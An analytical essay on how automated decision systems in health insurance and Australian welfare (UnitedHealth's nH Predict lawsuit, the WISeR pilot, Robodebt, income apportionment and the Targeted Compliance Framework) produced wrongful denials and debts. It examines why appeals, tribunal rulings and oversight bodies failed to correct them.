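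Both numbers are weak. The plaintiffs infer the first, a 90% error rate, from the share of denials reversed on appeal, which they state "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they expect to prove later. The second comes from a KFF report on a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Even if both were right, the wrongful share of denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Some of the plaintiffs' histories fit badly with a 90% error rate, because outside reviewers repeatedly upheld denials against them.

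Winning an appeal may not secure a patient's care for long. According to the complaint, one plaintiff, Glennette Kell, injured her leg in August 2023 and needed a metal frame pinned to it. Her doctor recommended about three months in a nursing facility. After two weeks UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying in two days. She appealed, and on 27 September the outside reviewer ruled that her care should continue. But UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before, and it sent a third on 5 October. She appealed again and lost, although she still could not walk.

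The plaintiffs allege that the company tells staff to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. If so, the company heard the reviewers and overruled them in practice, which is worse than never hearing the patient. But Kell's case alone does not prove such a policy, because a patient's need for nursing care can end between September and October, and the reviewer found that hers had.

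UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators at naviHealth, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can issue a denial, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

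Even if that is true, the tool could still affect who gets a denial. The company says coordinators use it to help set the date when they will review whether a patient should stay. A patient with a short predicted stay may be reviewed sooner, and a physician might then deny her care without looking at the prediction. UnitedHealth says coordinators make the final decision on dates using their clinical judgement. It also says they stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, so the argument now mainly concerns patients already in a facility.

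A US Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites this finding as relevant evidence. The finding supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but it does not separate nH Predict's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures, which were introduced at the same time. It also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

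No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with their claim that the company broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, why the company developed it, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated its employees. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

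The court also accepted UnitedHealth's unrebutted evidence that it does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals. At least two plaintiffs complain of denials at such hospitals, so the tool may not have been involved in those denials.

On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which holds, roughly, that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. This matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for having overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The court also told the two sides to propose new deadlines. Under the previous timetable, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case would have been ready for trial in December 2027.

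Other insurers face similar allegations in court. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, notes that naviHealth also served Humana, which is defending a class action over the same tool. Cigna faces a suit alleging that a different system let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

### Why patients do not appeal

Kell had surgery again in November 2023, and her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. According to the complaint, she went home instead because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. She had taken the first two of Felstiner and colleagues' steps, recognizing the harm and deciding whom to blame, but gave up on the third, claiming, because of what had happened before. If nobody asked UnitedHealth to cover that stay, her case would not be counted as a denial, let alone an appeal.

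Patients who do receive a denial often have little time or strength to appeal. Kell got two days' notice. Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, could speak only a few words when UnitedHealth ended her coverage. A patient who stays in the facility during an appeal may also have to pay the whole bill if she loses. The family of Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old after whom the case is named, say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year. He died while appeals were still pending. William Hull, another plaintiff, died before the lawsuit reached trial, and in July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let his executors take his place (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

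Sun Knowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* cites a KFF survey in which many people, including Medicare members, did not know how to file an appeal. Patients whose Medicare cover for a nursing stay is about to end also have to decide whether to appeal before they see the full reasons. Under federal rules, according to UnitedHealth's court filing, they get a standard notice first and the detailed explanation only if they appeal.

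A patient is even less likely to know that software played a part in the denial. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth rarely showed patients or doctors the tool's predictions and refused requests for them, saying they were proprietary. A patient who knew that the tool had predicted a 15-day stay by comparing her with other people could explain how she differed from them.

In the plaintiffs' accounts, having help made a large difference when disputing a denial. When UnitedHealth refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's recovery after open-heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, called the company to dispute one of his denials, and it eventually agreed to cover him.

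*Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, a study by Karusala and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2024, found similar problems in other public services. People contesting decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities faced serious barriers to using their rights, and often depended on lawyers or charity workers to overcome them. The researchers argue that the operator should take on more of the work of preventing wrongful refusals and helping people contest them. They did not study health insurance, but sick people have, if anything, less energy for paperwork than people looking for housing.

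### Who saves money when nobody appeals

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, and many members also pay a premium. When the insurer refuses care and nobody appeals, it keeps the money it would have spent on that care.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 nursing stays that would have cost it $8,000 each. If patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80, the insurer pays $640,000 and saves $7.36 million. If a new helpline doubles the number of appeals and patients win the same share, the insurer pays another $640,000. The insurer therefore has the same financial reason not to run the helpline whether the denials were right or wrong.

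UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage in the hope that private plans would control costs better than the government, and that regulators accept reviews of this kind as a way to reduce inappropriate care. If a patient would do just as well at home, refusing to pay for a nursing facility is reasonable, and some of the savings may reach members as lower premiums or extra benefits. But unless somebody appeals, the insurer gains just as much from a wrongful refusal as from a justified one.

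When an insurer wrongly refuses to cover care, the patient goes without it or her family pays for it. Taxpayers may also pay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth encouraged some patients to move to traditional Medicare, where the government would have to cover their care.

### The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for very few services, but in January 2026 the government began testing wider use of it in six states. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to treatments such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. For-profit contractors use AI tools to process the requests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

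Early reports mostly concern delays. In a Washington State Hospital Association survey published by Sen. Cantwell's office, hospitals said approvals were taking four to eight weeks, up from about two. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections.

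Hospitals have a financial interest here, since they earn nothing from a procedure awaiting approval. The comparison also combines the effect of AI with that of adding prior authorization where there had been little or none, which would probably cause some delay even if people did all the reviews. The pilot is also still small, and *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis reposted by InsuranceNewsNet, projected only a modest effect in its first year because relatively few patients use the services it covers.

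The contractors' pay is a more serious worry. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, objects that the scheme pays companies for denying claims, DHInsights reports. A contractor paid this way would benefit, as insurers do, from denials that nobody appeals. Cantwell has asked the government to publish the number of denials and the contractors' financial gains.

Doctors and hospitals have complained of high initial denial rates, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*, but their complaints don't show how high the rates are. In June 2026, a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked Medicare for the number of requests that contractors had approved, denied and dismissed in each state, as well as the appeal rate and the five most common reasons for dismissal. Those reasons could matter a good deal. If a contractor dismisses a request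 over a missing form, the patient still goes without treatment, but the denial rate does not rise.

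## Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Few Australians appealed false welfare debts, just as few Medicare patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for their care. Several hundred Australians did appeal, and in most of those cases a tribunal found the government's method unreliable. Officials corrected the debts of those who won but kept using the method on everyone else.

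The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and aimed to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they declared. The Department of Human Services ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and question witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out its findings chapter by chapter.

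### How averaging produced false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone with no work this fortnight can get help even if she earned plenty earlier in the year. Robodebt's software compared the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared. If the two did not match, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period her employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then calculated the benefit she would have received at that steady income and treated anything she had been paid above that as a debt.

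Robodebt could easily miscalculate what students owed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford explained in an article for Austaxpolicy. In an example with invented amounts, a student receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from July to December and earns nothing. She then finishes her course, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above $100 a fortnight. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

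| July to December, per fortnight | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the 10% penalty the department could add. Whether she had declared her income honestly did not affect the calculation. If her employer had reported that she started in January, the software would have placed all her earnings after she stopped claiming and found no debt.

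Robodebt was simple automation, without machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of it as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Staff had used income averaging before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that it matched her real income. Each year they had reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, and had asked employers for details when recipients could not explain them. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

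The department had good reason to expect errors. Its data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable incomes. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and the amounts differed in just over 95% of cases. Some of the differences may have been small, but this was still a very poor result for a method about to replace the staff.

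Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, so he is not a neutral observer, but he takes the number of debts from a class action settlement and later settlements.

The total amount of money involved is unclear. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total repaid or written off at $1.751 billion, but the Commission's overview can be read as saying that the government wrote off that much in addition to the refunds. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million, which brings the total to about $2.3 billion on Carney's reading and about $3 billion on the other.

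### Letters without a phone number

The promised savings depended on keeping people away from staff. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", the employees who set up the system left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department also told its compliance officers to send callers back to the website, which sometimes stopped working.

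In trials in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond. Many letters went to old addresses, since the department was asking about income from up to five years earlier. Its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. People who logged on and confirmed their annual earnings got no warning that the software would average them. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even someone who felt sure she owed nothing would have struggled to say where the mistake was.

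When a patient doesn't contest an insurer's refusal, the refusal stands and the insurer gains. Robodebt went further and used people's silence as grounds for a debt. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on income averaging.

Some of the department's staff also complained. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She then went to her directors, and in January 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

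### Rulings that stayed private

A person who disputed a debt first had to ask the department for an internal review. If that failed, she could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first level heard cases in private and did not publish its rulings, though under a later reform, rulings against the department can no longer be kept secret.

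On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person had been overpaid or create a legal debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had the legal power to obtain. He made four more rulings against the scheme that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

A lawyer in the department looked for grounds to appeal the March ruling and found none, because it contained no error of law. The department therefore followed Carney's directions in that case but kept averaging in others. It argued that it could keep averaging because not every member of the tribunal agreed with him. But the law required officials to pay due regard to relevant rulings, and the two departments had agreed to consider an appeal whenever a significant point of law needed clarifying. An appeal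 would have gone to the tribunal's second level, where the public could have read the result.

The department said it chose not to appeal to spare the person who had won another round of hearings. That can be a decent reason, but the Commission was openly cynical about it and pointed out that concern for one recipient had to be weighed against doubts about the legality of the whole programme. A case from 4 May 2018 supports that cynicism. Social Services began an appeal and then dropped it. A government lawyer had noted that the appeal would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the "whole approach".

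The department also didn't tell tribunal members about earlier rulings, or that it had chosen not to appeal them. Each member therefore had to work out the law afresh, and recipients had to make arguments that others had already won.

The Canberra Times reports that the Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied, because the department had used averaging, that a debt was accurate. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the Commission found that it did so without considering the relevant law.

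On the Commission's figures, the tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of these 545 cases, close to the 81% of appeals that Medicare Advantage patients won in 2024. The cases are just as poor a sample of all Robodebt decisions. Carney estimates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, and even 545 cases would be only about one in 1,460. But the department didn't need a representative sample, because Carney had found a fault in the method that affected every debt based on averaging alone.

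### Why nobody acted on the rulings

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Commission she had not read the March ruling. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all.

That is about 33 decisions per employee per year, or one every week and a half. The staff had other work, and seeing what a ruling means for a national programme is harder than reading it, so her answer isn't absurd. But it doesn't explain this case, because somebody had already picked out the important rulings. In April 2017 Bundy sent the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, a document summarising tribunal cases about Robodebt. By 18 May an updated version included Carney's ruling and noted that there were no grounds for appeal.

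The Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, following the legal principles in them or bringing important cases to senior officials. The existing procedures were mostly for managing individual cases. Musolino accepted that she had been responsible for setting up such a system and had failed to do so.

One of Carney's rulings did reach the head of the department, Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell. Musolino told her about it in February 2018, and Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino wrongly replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. The Commission thought it reasonable for Leon, who was new to the job, to trust her chief lawyer.

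### Legal advice

The department could have learned that averaging was unlawful before anyone appealed. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet in March no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation, and it claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

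The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments prepared the Robodebt proposal.

In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for the department's first legal advice on averaging. The royal commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the advice because she feared the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Social Services did get new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or court decision that allowed it.

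Social Services later asked the law firm Clayton Utz for its opinion. In August 2018 the firm replied with a draft saying that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Social Services paid the bill, never asked for a final version and did nothing with the draft.

### Oversight bodies that relied on the department

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first gave his office only the new, favourable advice. When his staff pressed for more, it sent the 2014 advice too, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this too as corrupt conduct. It did not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors,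 because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

The Ombudsman's inquiry began as a way for complaints about Robodebt to reach the government. Its report of April 2017 criticised the scheme's technical problems but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then quoted the report in the scheme's defence whenever anyone questioned whether it was legal.

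The royal commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office. Its staff could see that the answers were incomplete and inconsistent, but the office neither used its power to compel better ones nor obtained its own legal advice. In 2019 the office drafted a section that raised the question of legality again, but removed it after Leon objected. She told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain". Within three weeks government lawyers had advised her department otherwise, but she did not correct her statement.

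Two smaller bodies did no better. The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which tracks important legal problems across government, asked in January 2017 whether Robodebt was one of them. It dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation with Musolino. The Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, carried out three narrow assessments of how agencies handled personal data. These assessments did not give the Commissioner the power to demand documents that a formal investigation would have.

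All three bodies preferred to cooperate with the agencies they oversaw. This is usually sensible, because most agencies are not hiding anything and cooperation is quicker. With Robodebt, it meant that the bodies relied on answers from the people who had the most to lose by being honest.

### What press reports changed

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers, broadcasters and social media carried many stories about false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, explaining why averaging gave wrong results.

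Tudge took some of the criticism seriously and made several improvements to the process. The department added a check by staff before the software could average anyone's income, and for several months it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but not finished their review. But Tudge left averaging in place because he believed a Cabinet decision bound him to it. Over the three financial years from 2017–18, the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

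The government also attacked its critics. It released information about individual recipients who had complained, which the Commission called an abuse of Tudge's power as a minister. When a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts, Tudge dictated a reply in under 15 minutes, but it did not address incorrect debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces this part of the Commission's report.

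By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The Commission found that such deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but never to review the scheme.

### The court cases that ended averaging

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a welfare recipient, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The department eventually used other evidence to reduce the debt to nothing, hoping this would end the case, instead of defending income averaging in court. It had dealt with people who won at the tribunal in much the same way.

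This time the case brought in lawyers from outside the department. In March the Australian Government Solicitor's office advised that Masterton had a good case and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. The department took five months to send him the question. On 24 September he answered that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the right period.

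Amato had brought a second case in June, and after the Solicitor-General's opinion the government had no arguable defence. On 19 November 2019 it announced it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. It settled with Amato soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show a debt existed. Carney had reached the same conclusion more than two and a half years earlier. The declaration was public, and the department could not limit its effect to one person's case.

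### Whether officials did not know or did not want to know

Some of the evidence suggests the organisation was bad at passing information upward. Nobody collected the tribunal's rulings. In 2016 officials briefed the minister on record numbers of reviews and left out the problems staff had reported. In 2018 they told a new minister, Michael Keenan, that the legal basis was "sound". The Commission accepted that two senior officials at Social Services never heard about the draft from Clayton Utz. Even the Solicitor-General's opinion took five weeks to reach the minister and more than six to reach Social Services.

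The 2015 budget promised savings of $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings to come from Robodebt. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, so false debts counted the same as real ones. One manager spoke of a fear of delivering bad news. The Commission concluded that Musolino did not recommend outside legal advice because she knew her superiors didn't want it.

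Evidence also suggests that Campbell avoided unwelcome information. Besides reportedly stopping the legal advice, she decided in 2017, according to the Commission, that the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not deliver a critical report they had almost finished. These findings rest partly on inference. Campbell told the Commission that her failure to correct the misleading Cabinet proposal was an oversight, but it did not believe her. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Campbell, Musolino and Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It applied a legal test to a few specific events and did not decide whether they had been willing to hear bad news.

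I think a choice not to know explains more of what senior officials did from January 2017 onwards than poor communication does. By then the newspapers were widely reporting the objections, and a single letter to the Solicitor-General could have settled the matter. Poor communication better explains why Keenan did not act, and perhaps why Bundy didn't. The two explanations are connected, because staff who see that nobody wants a warning stop sending it, and their superiors can then truthfully say they never received one. Neither explanation fits Withnell and Wilson, who knew about the objections and misled others about them. Some people in government never received the feedback because others had already overruled it.

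### How much earlier it could have stopped

| Warning | Date | Time until averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First advice from Social Services' lawyers | Late 2014 | About five years |
| Widespread press reports | January 2017 | About 34 months |
| Carney's first ruling | 8 March 2017 | 32 months |
| Draft advice from Clayton Utz | 14 August 2018 | 15 months |
| Draft advice from the Government Solicitor | 27 March 2019 | Nearly 8 months |
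| Solicitor-General's opinion | 24 September 2019 | 8 weeks |

The 2014 advice could have prevented the scheme. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned Robodebt or changed it drastically at the beginning of 2017.

Carney's ruling justified asking the Solicitor-General for an opinion, though it alone might not have justified ending a national programme immediately, since other tribunal members disagreed with him. In 2019 the government took nearly eight months to end averaging after the first serious outside advice, and it wasted much of that time. If it had started with Carney's ruling and moved at the same pace, it would have ended averaging around the start of November 2017, two years earlier than it did.

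By late January 2017, about 99,000 people had debts from averaging under the online system, compared with the 526,000 who had received false debts by the end of the scheme. The first figure excludes debts from the manual version that ran before the website opened, so the difference between the two figures overstates how many people an early stop would have spared. Even so, most of the false debts probably came after the press had explained what was wrong with them.

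## Australia's complaint routes after Robodebt

In October 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal whose unpublished rulings had failed to stop Robodebt. The new Administrative Review Tribunal has several powers the old one lacked, and the royal commission's report inspired some of them.

### What the new tribunal can do

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes the main changes. A Guidance and Appeals Panel, led by a judge or an experienced lawyer, can take cases that matter beyond the people involved and rehear some that the tribunal has already decided. Tribunal members who are not judges must take the panel's decisions into account. This makes it harder for a department to dismiss a ruling because members disagree, as Human Services did with Carney's. The tribunal must also publish any decision that its president thinks has significant legal or policy implications,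 and can make an agency attend a hearing.

The tribunal's president can also notify ministers and agencies of a "systemic issue". The current president, Kyrou, explains how he does this in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues* (2026). He looks for a policy, practice or reading of the law that an agency applies repeatedly and that harms the people affected. The tribunal finishes over 65,000 cases a year, too many for him to spot every such pattern himself, so he has asked all its members and staff to report them.

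A notice also goes to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the government revived in the same reform. The notice does not oblige the agency to change anything, but the agency or minister has three months to tell the Council what they are doing about the problem. The Council must describe the notice and the reply in its annual report, and may hold an inquiry.

### How four agencies used rulings

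A published ruling achieves little if nobody at the agency acts on it. In January 2024, before the new tribunal opened, the Ombudsman began examining four agencies that together accounted for almost 96% of tribunal cases. They were Services Australia (formerly Human Services), the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency and Comcare, which handles workers' compensation. His office studied their documents, held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff, and assessed the agencies against six principles.

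| Principle | What it requires | Main finding or advice |
|---|---|---|
| A strategic vision | An agency-wide plan for learning from rulings | No agency had a public one; Comcare and the disability agency had internal ones |
| Constructive engagement | Clear procedures for taking part in cases | Mostly sound |
| Action oriented | Acting on problems that rulings expose, or appealing | Staff rarely started test cases |
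| Appropriately supportive | Passing lessons to the original decision-makers | Lessons often stayed with the lawyers |
| Inquiring, data driven and reflective | Looking for patterns in the results | No agency paid much attention to settled cases |
| Improvement focused | Using results to make better decisions | Report trends to senior executives every quarter |

Ignoring settlements leaves out most of the evidence. About three-quarters of Comcare cases and disability plan disputes end in a settlement, as do up to 81% of Centrelink cases that reach a second review. An agency can settle every complaint about a fault without asking why the complaints continue.

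Services Australia had improved since Robodebt. One of its branches now checked every ruling for wider implications before sending it to the staff who would carry it out. However, the evidence for this improvement came from the agency's own documents and staff, and the Ombudsman did not interview people who had appealed.

He praised Comcare most. It cut its open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023, and attributed the drop to a strategy that set targets for finishing cases within a year and for winning them. However, the drop is only a proxy for better decisions, because Comcare could also have achieved it by settling faster.

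### The income apportionment dispute

Centrelink calculates benefits by the fortnight, but an employer's pay period often overlaps two benefit fortnights. Until December 2020 the law required Centrelink to count income in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Payslips rarely showed which days someone had worked, so Centrelink divided the pay between the fortnights, a practice called income apportionment. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) says the legislation did not authorise this practice.

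Robodebt spread earnings over as much as a year, while apportionment spread them over neighbouring fortnights, so its errors were usually smaller and could be in either direction. The invented benefit from the Robodebt example pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Suppose a casual worker on this benefit does all her shifts in one benefit fortnight, but Centrelink assigns half her pay to the next.

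| Earnings | Correct benefit over two fortnights | Benefit under apportionment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | $500 | $300 |
| $800 | $650 | $700 |

If Centrelink had paid her correctly and later checked her record by apportionment, it would have calculated a false debt of $200 from the first row. Up to three million people may be affected, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* reports that the median affected debt was $330 and the average debt was 19 years old.

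From about mid-2022, the department used a different method for old debts. If nobody could establish when a person had earned the money, the department counted it as income on the date the person received it. Tribunal members disagreed about whether this was lawful. The department, the tribunal and Matthew Chaplin, a former youth allowance recipient, agreed to use his case as a test.

In August 2024 the old tribunal rejected both sides' readings of the law and adopted its own, in a ruling known as FTXB after the pseudonym it gave Chaplin. He owed $806.16 under either the department's reading or the tribunal's, and he appealed.

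That October, the department announced that it would pause most affected cases until the court ruled. If someone needed a decision sooner, it would apply its own reading of the law. This looks like Robodebt in that the department had heard the tribunal and overruled it, but this time it did so publicly and promised to tell people about the appeal and warn them that their debts might change. Kyrou (2024) wrote in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* that the department's staff had acted in good faith.

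If a department can disregard a tribunal's ruling, only people who appeal benefit from it. But if the department follows a ruling that a court later overturns, it may have to redo thousands of decisions. In June 2026, the High Court of Australia unanimously favoured the department's reading in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*, so following the tribunal would have meant applying the wrong rule for almost two years. However, the department could not have been sure of that outcome in 2024, and Human Services had also preferred its own reading during Robodebt.

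The High Court upheld only the newer method. Parliament had already made apportionment lawful retrospectively in December 2025. The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) covers income earned from July 1991 to December 2020, and people can apply for up to $600 for each affected debt. Carney puts the total cost of the solution at $286 million and explains that Centrelink could not recalculate the debts accurately without knowing which days people had worked. Centrelink had the power to ask employers but chose not to do so routinely.

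The government also considered cancelling all the debts, but said this would be unfair to other debtors. The Ombudsman found that argument weak because the government had caused the error. The feedback did lead to a change, but mostly in the law Centrelink had broken.

### What became of the tribunal's notices

Kyrou wrote to the department two weeks after its announcement and issued his first notice on 16 December 2024. He asked the Administrative Review Council to examine whether an agency should follow the tribunal's reading of a law until a court overturns it. In March 2025 the Council decided not to hold an inquiry, and it later chose to write guidance instead.

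The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) came out 18 months after the notice and six days after the High Court ended the dispute. The statement says an agency may appeal, ask for a ruling to be suspended or pause the affected cases. Otherwise it must apply the law as the court or tribunal reads it. Under this guidance, the department could not have used its own reading for people who asked for a decision. The guidance came too late for them, but it may help in future disputes. The Council had already seen another agency announce that it would not follow a court's interpretation.

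The second notice, in September 2025, concerned tax refunds. The tax office automatically takes people's refunds to repay alleged overpayments of family benefits, without checking whether they need the money for necessities or already have a repayment plan. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern and reported it to the president through a senior colleague. The reform should work this way, with people who handle individual cases connecting them and passing the problem on.

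However, the tax office said it had already been working on the issue with other agencies since May 2024, 16 months before the notice (ATO, 2025). It also maintains that the tribunal cannot review its decision to take a refund. The Council opened an inquiry in November 2025 and had not finished it by the end of July 2026.

### How jobseekers lost payments after the law changed

Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised jobseekers who miss required tasks, such as attending appointments and applying for work. Private employment providers, paid by the government, set most people's tasks. A person who misses one without a valid reason can get a demerit and have her payment suspended. After five demerits, she enters the "Penalty Zone" if officials decide that she is capable of meeting her requirements. Her first failure in the zone costs her a week's payment and the second costs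 two. The third leads to cancellation, and she must wait four weeks and reapply.

Services Australia staff decide whether a person in this zone had a reasonable excuse. Software then applies the penalty according to business rules, so this is simple automation, like Robodebt.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who repeatedly failed to meet its requirements without an excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so staff had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as staff recorded that the person had no excuse, and nobody considered whether the penalty was appropriate.

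The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The 985 cancellations affected 964 people before they stopped in July 2024. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reported that 46% of those people were Indigenous Australians, who made up 16% of people using the main employment service.

### Where someone could have seen the error

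The error involved many parties, including the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy and the software, and Services Australia, which makes the payments.

| People in the chain | What they did, knew or assumed |
|---|---|
| Parliament | Passed "may", with an explanatory document that expected no change in procedures |
| DEWR's policy team | Knew about the automation and assumed the lawyers did too |
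| DEWR's lawyers | Assumed the policy team understood the new wording, and did not consider its effect on automated cancellations |
| Services Australia's officials | Asked about the removal of "must", then accepted that nothing would change |
| Programmers and testers | Checked the software against business rules that still omitted the new choice |
| Services Australia's decision-makers | Recorded that a person had no excuse, which triggered the cancellation |
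| Employment providers | Dealt with jobseekers but passed on too little about their circumstances |
| Jobseekers | Knew their circumstances but got too little explanation of their penalties |

In April 2021, a year before the new law took effect, Services Australia and DEWR had their best chance to ask at what point in the process an official could decide not to cancel. Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. They met within days, and DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill was meant to support existing processes. The Ombudsman saw no record of Services Australia working out how a discretion would fit with automatic cancellation.

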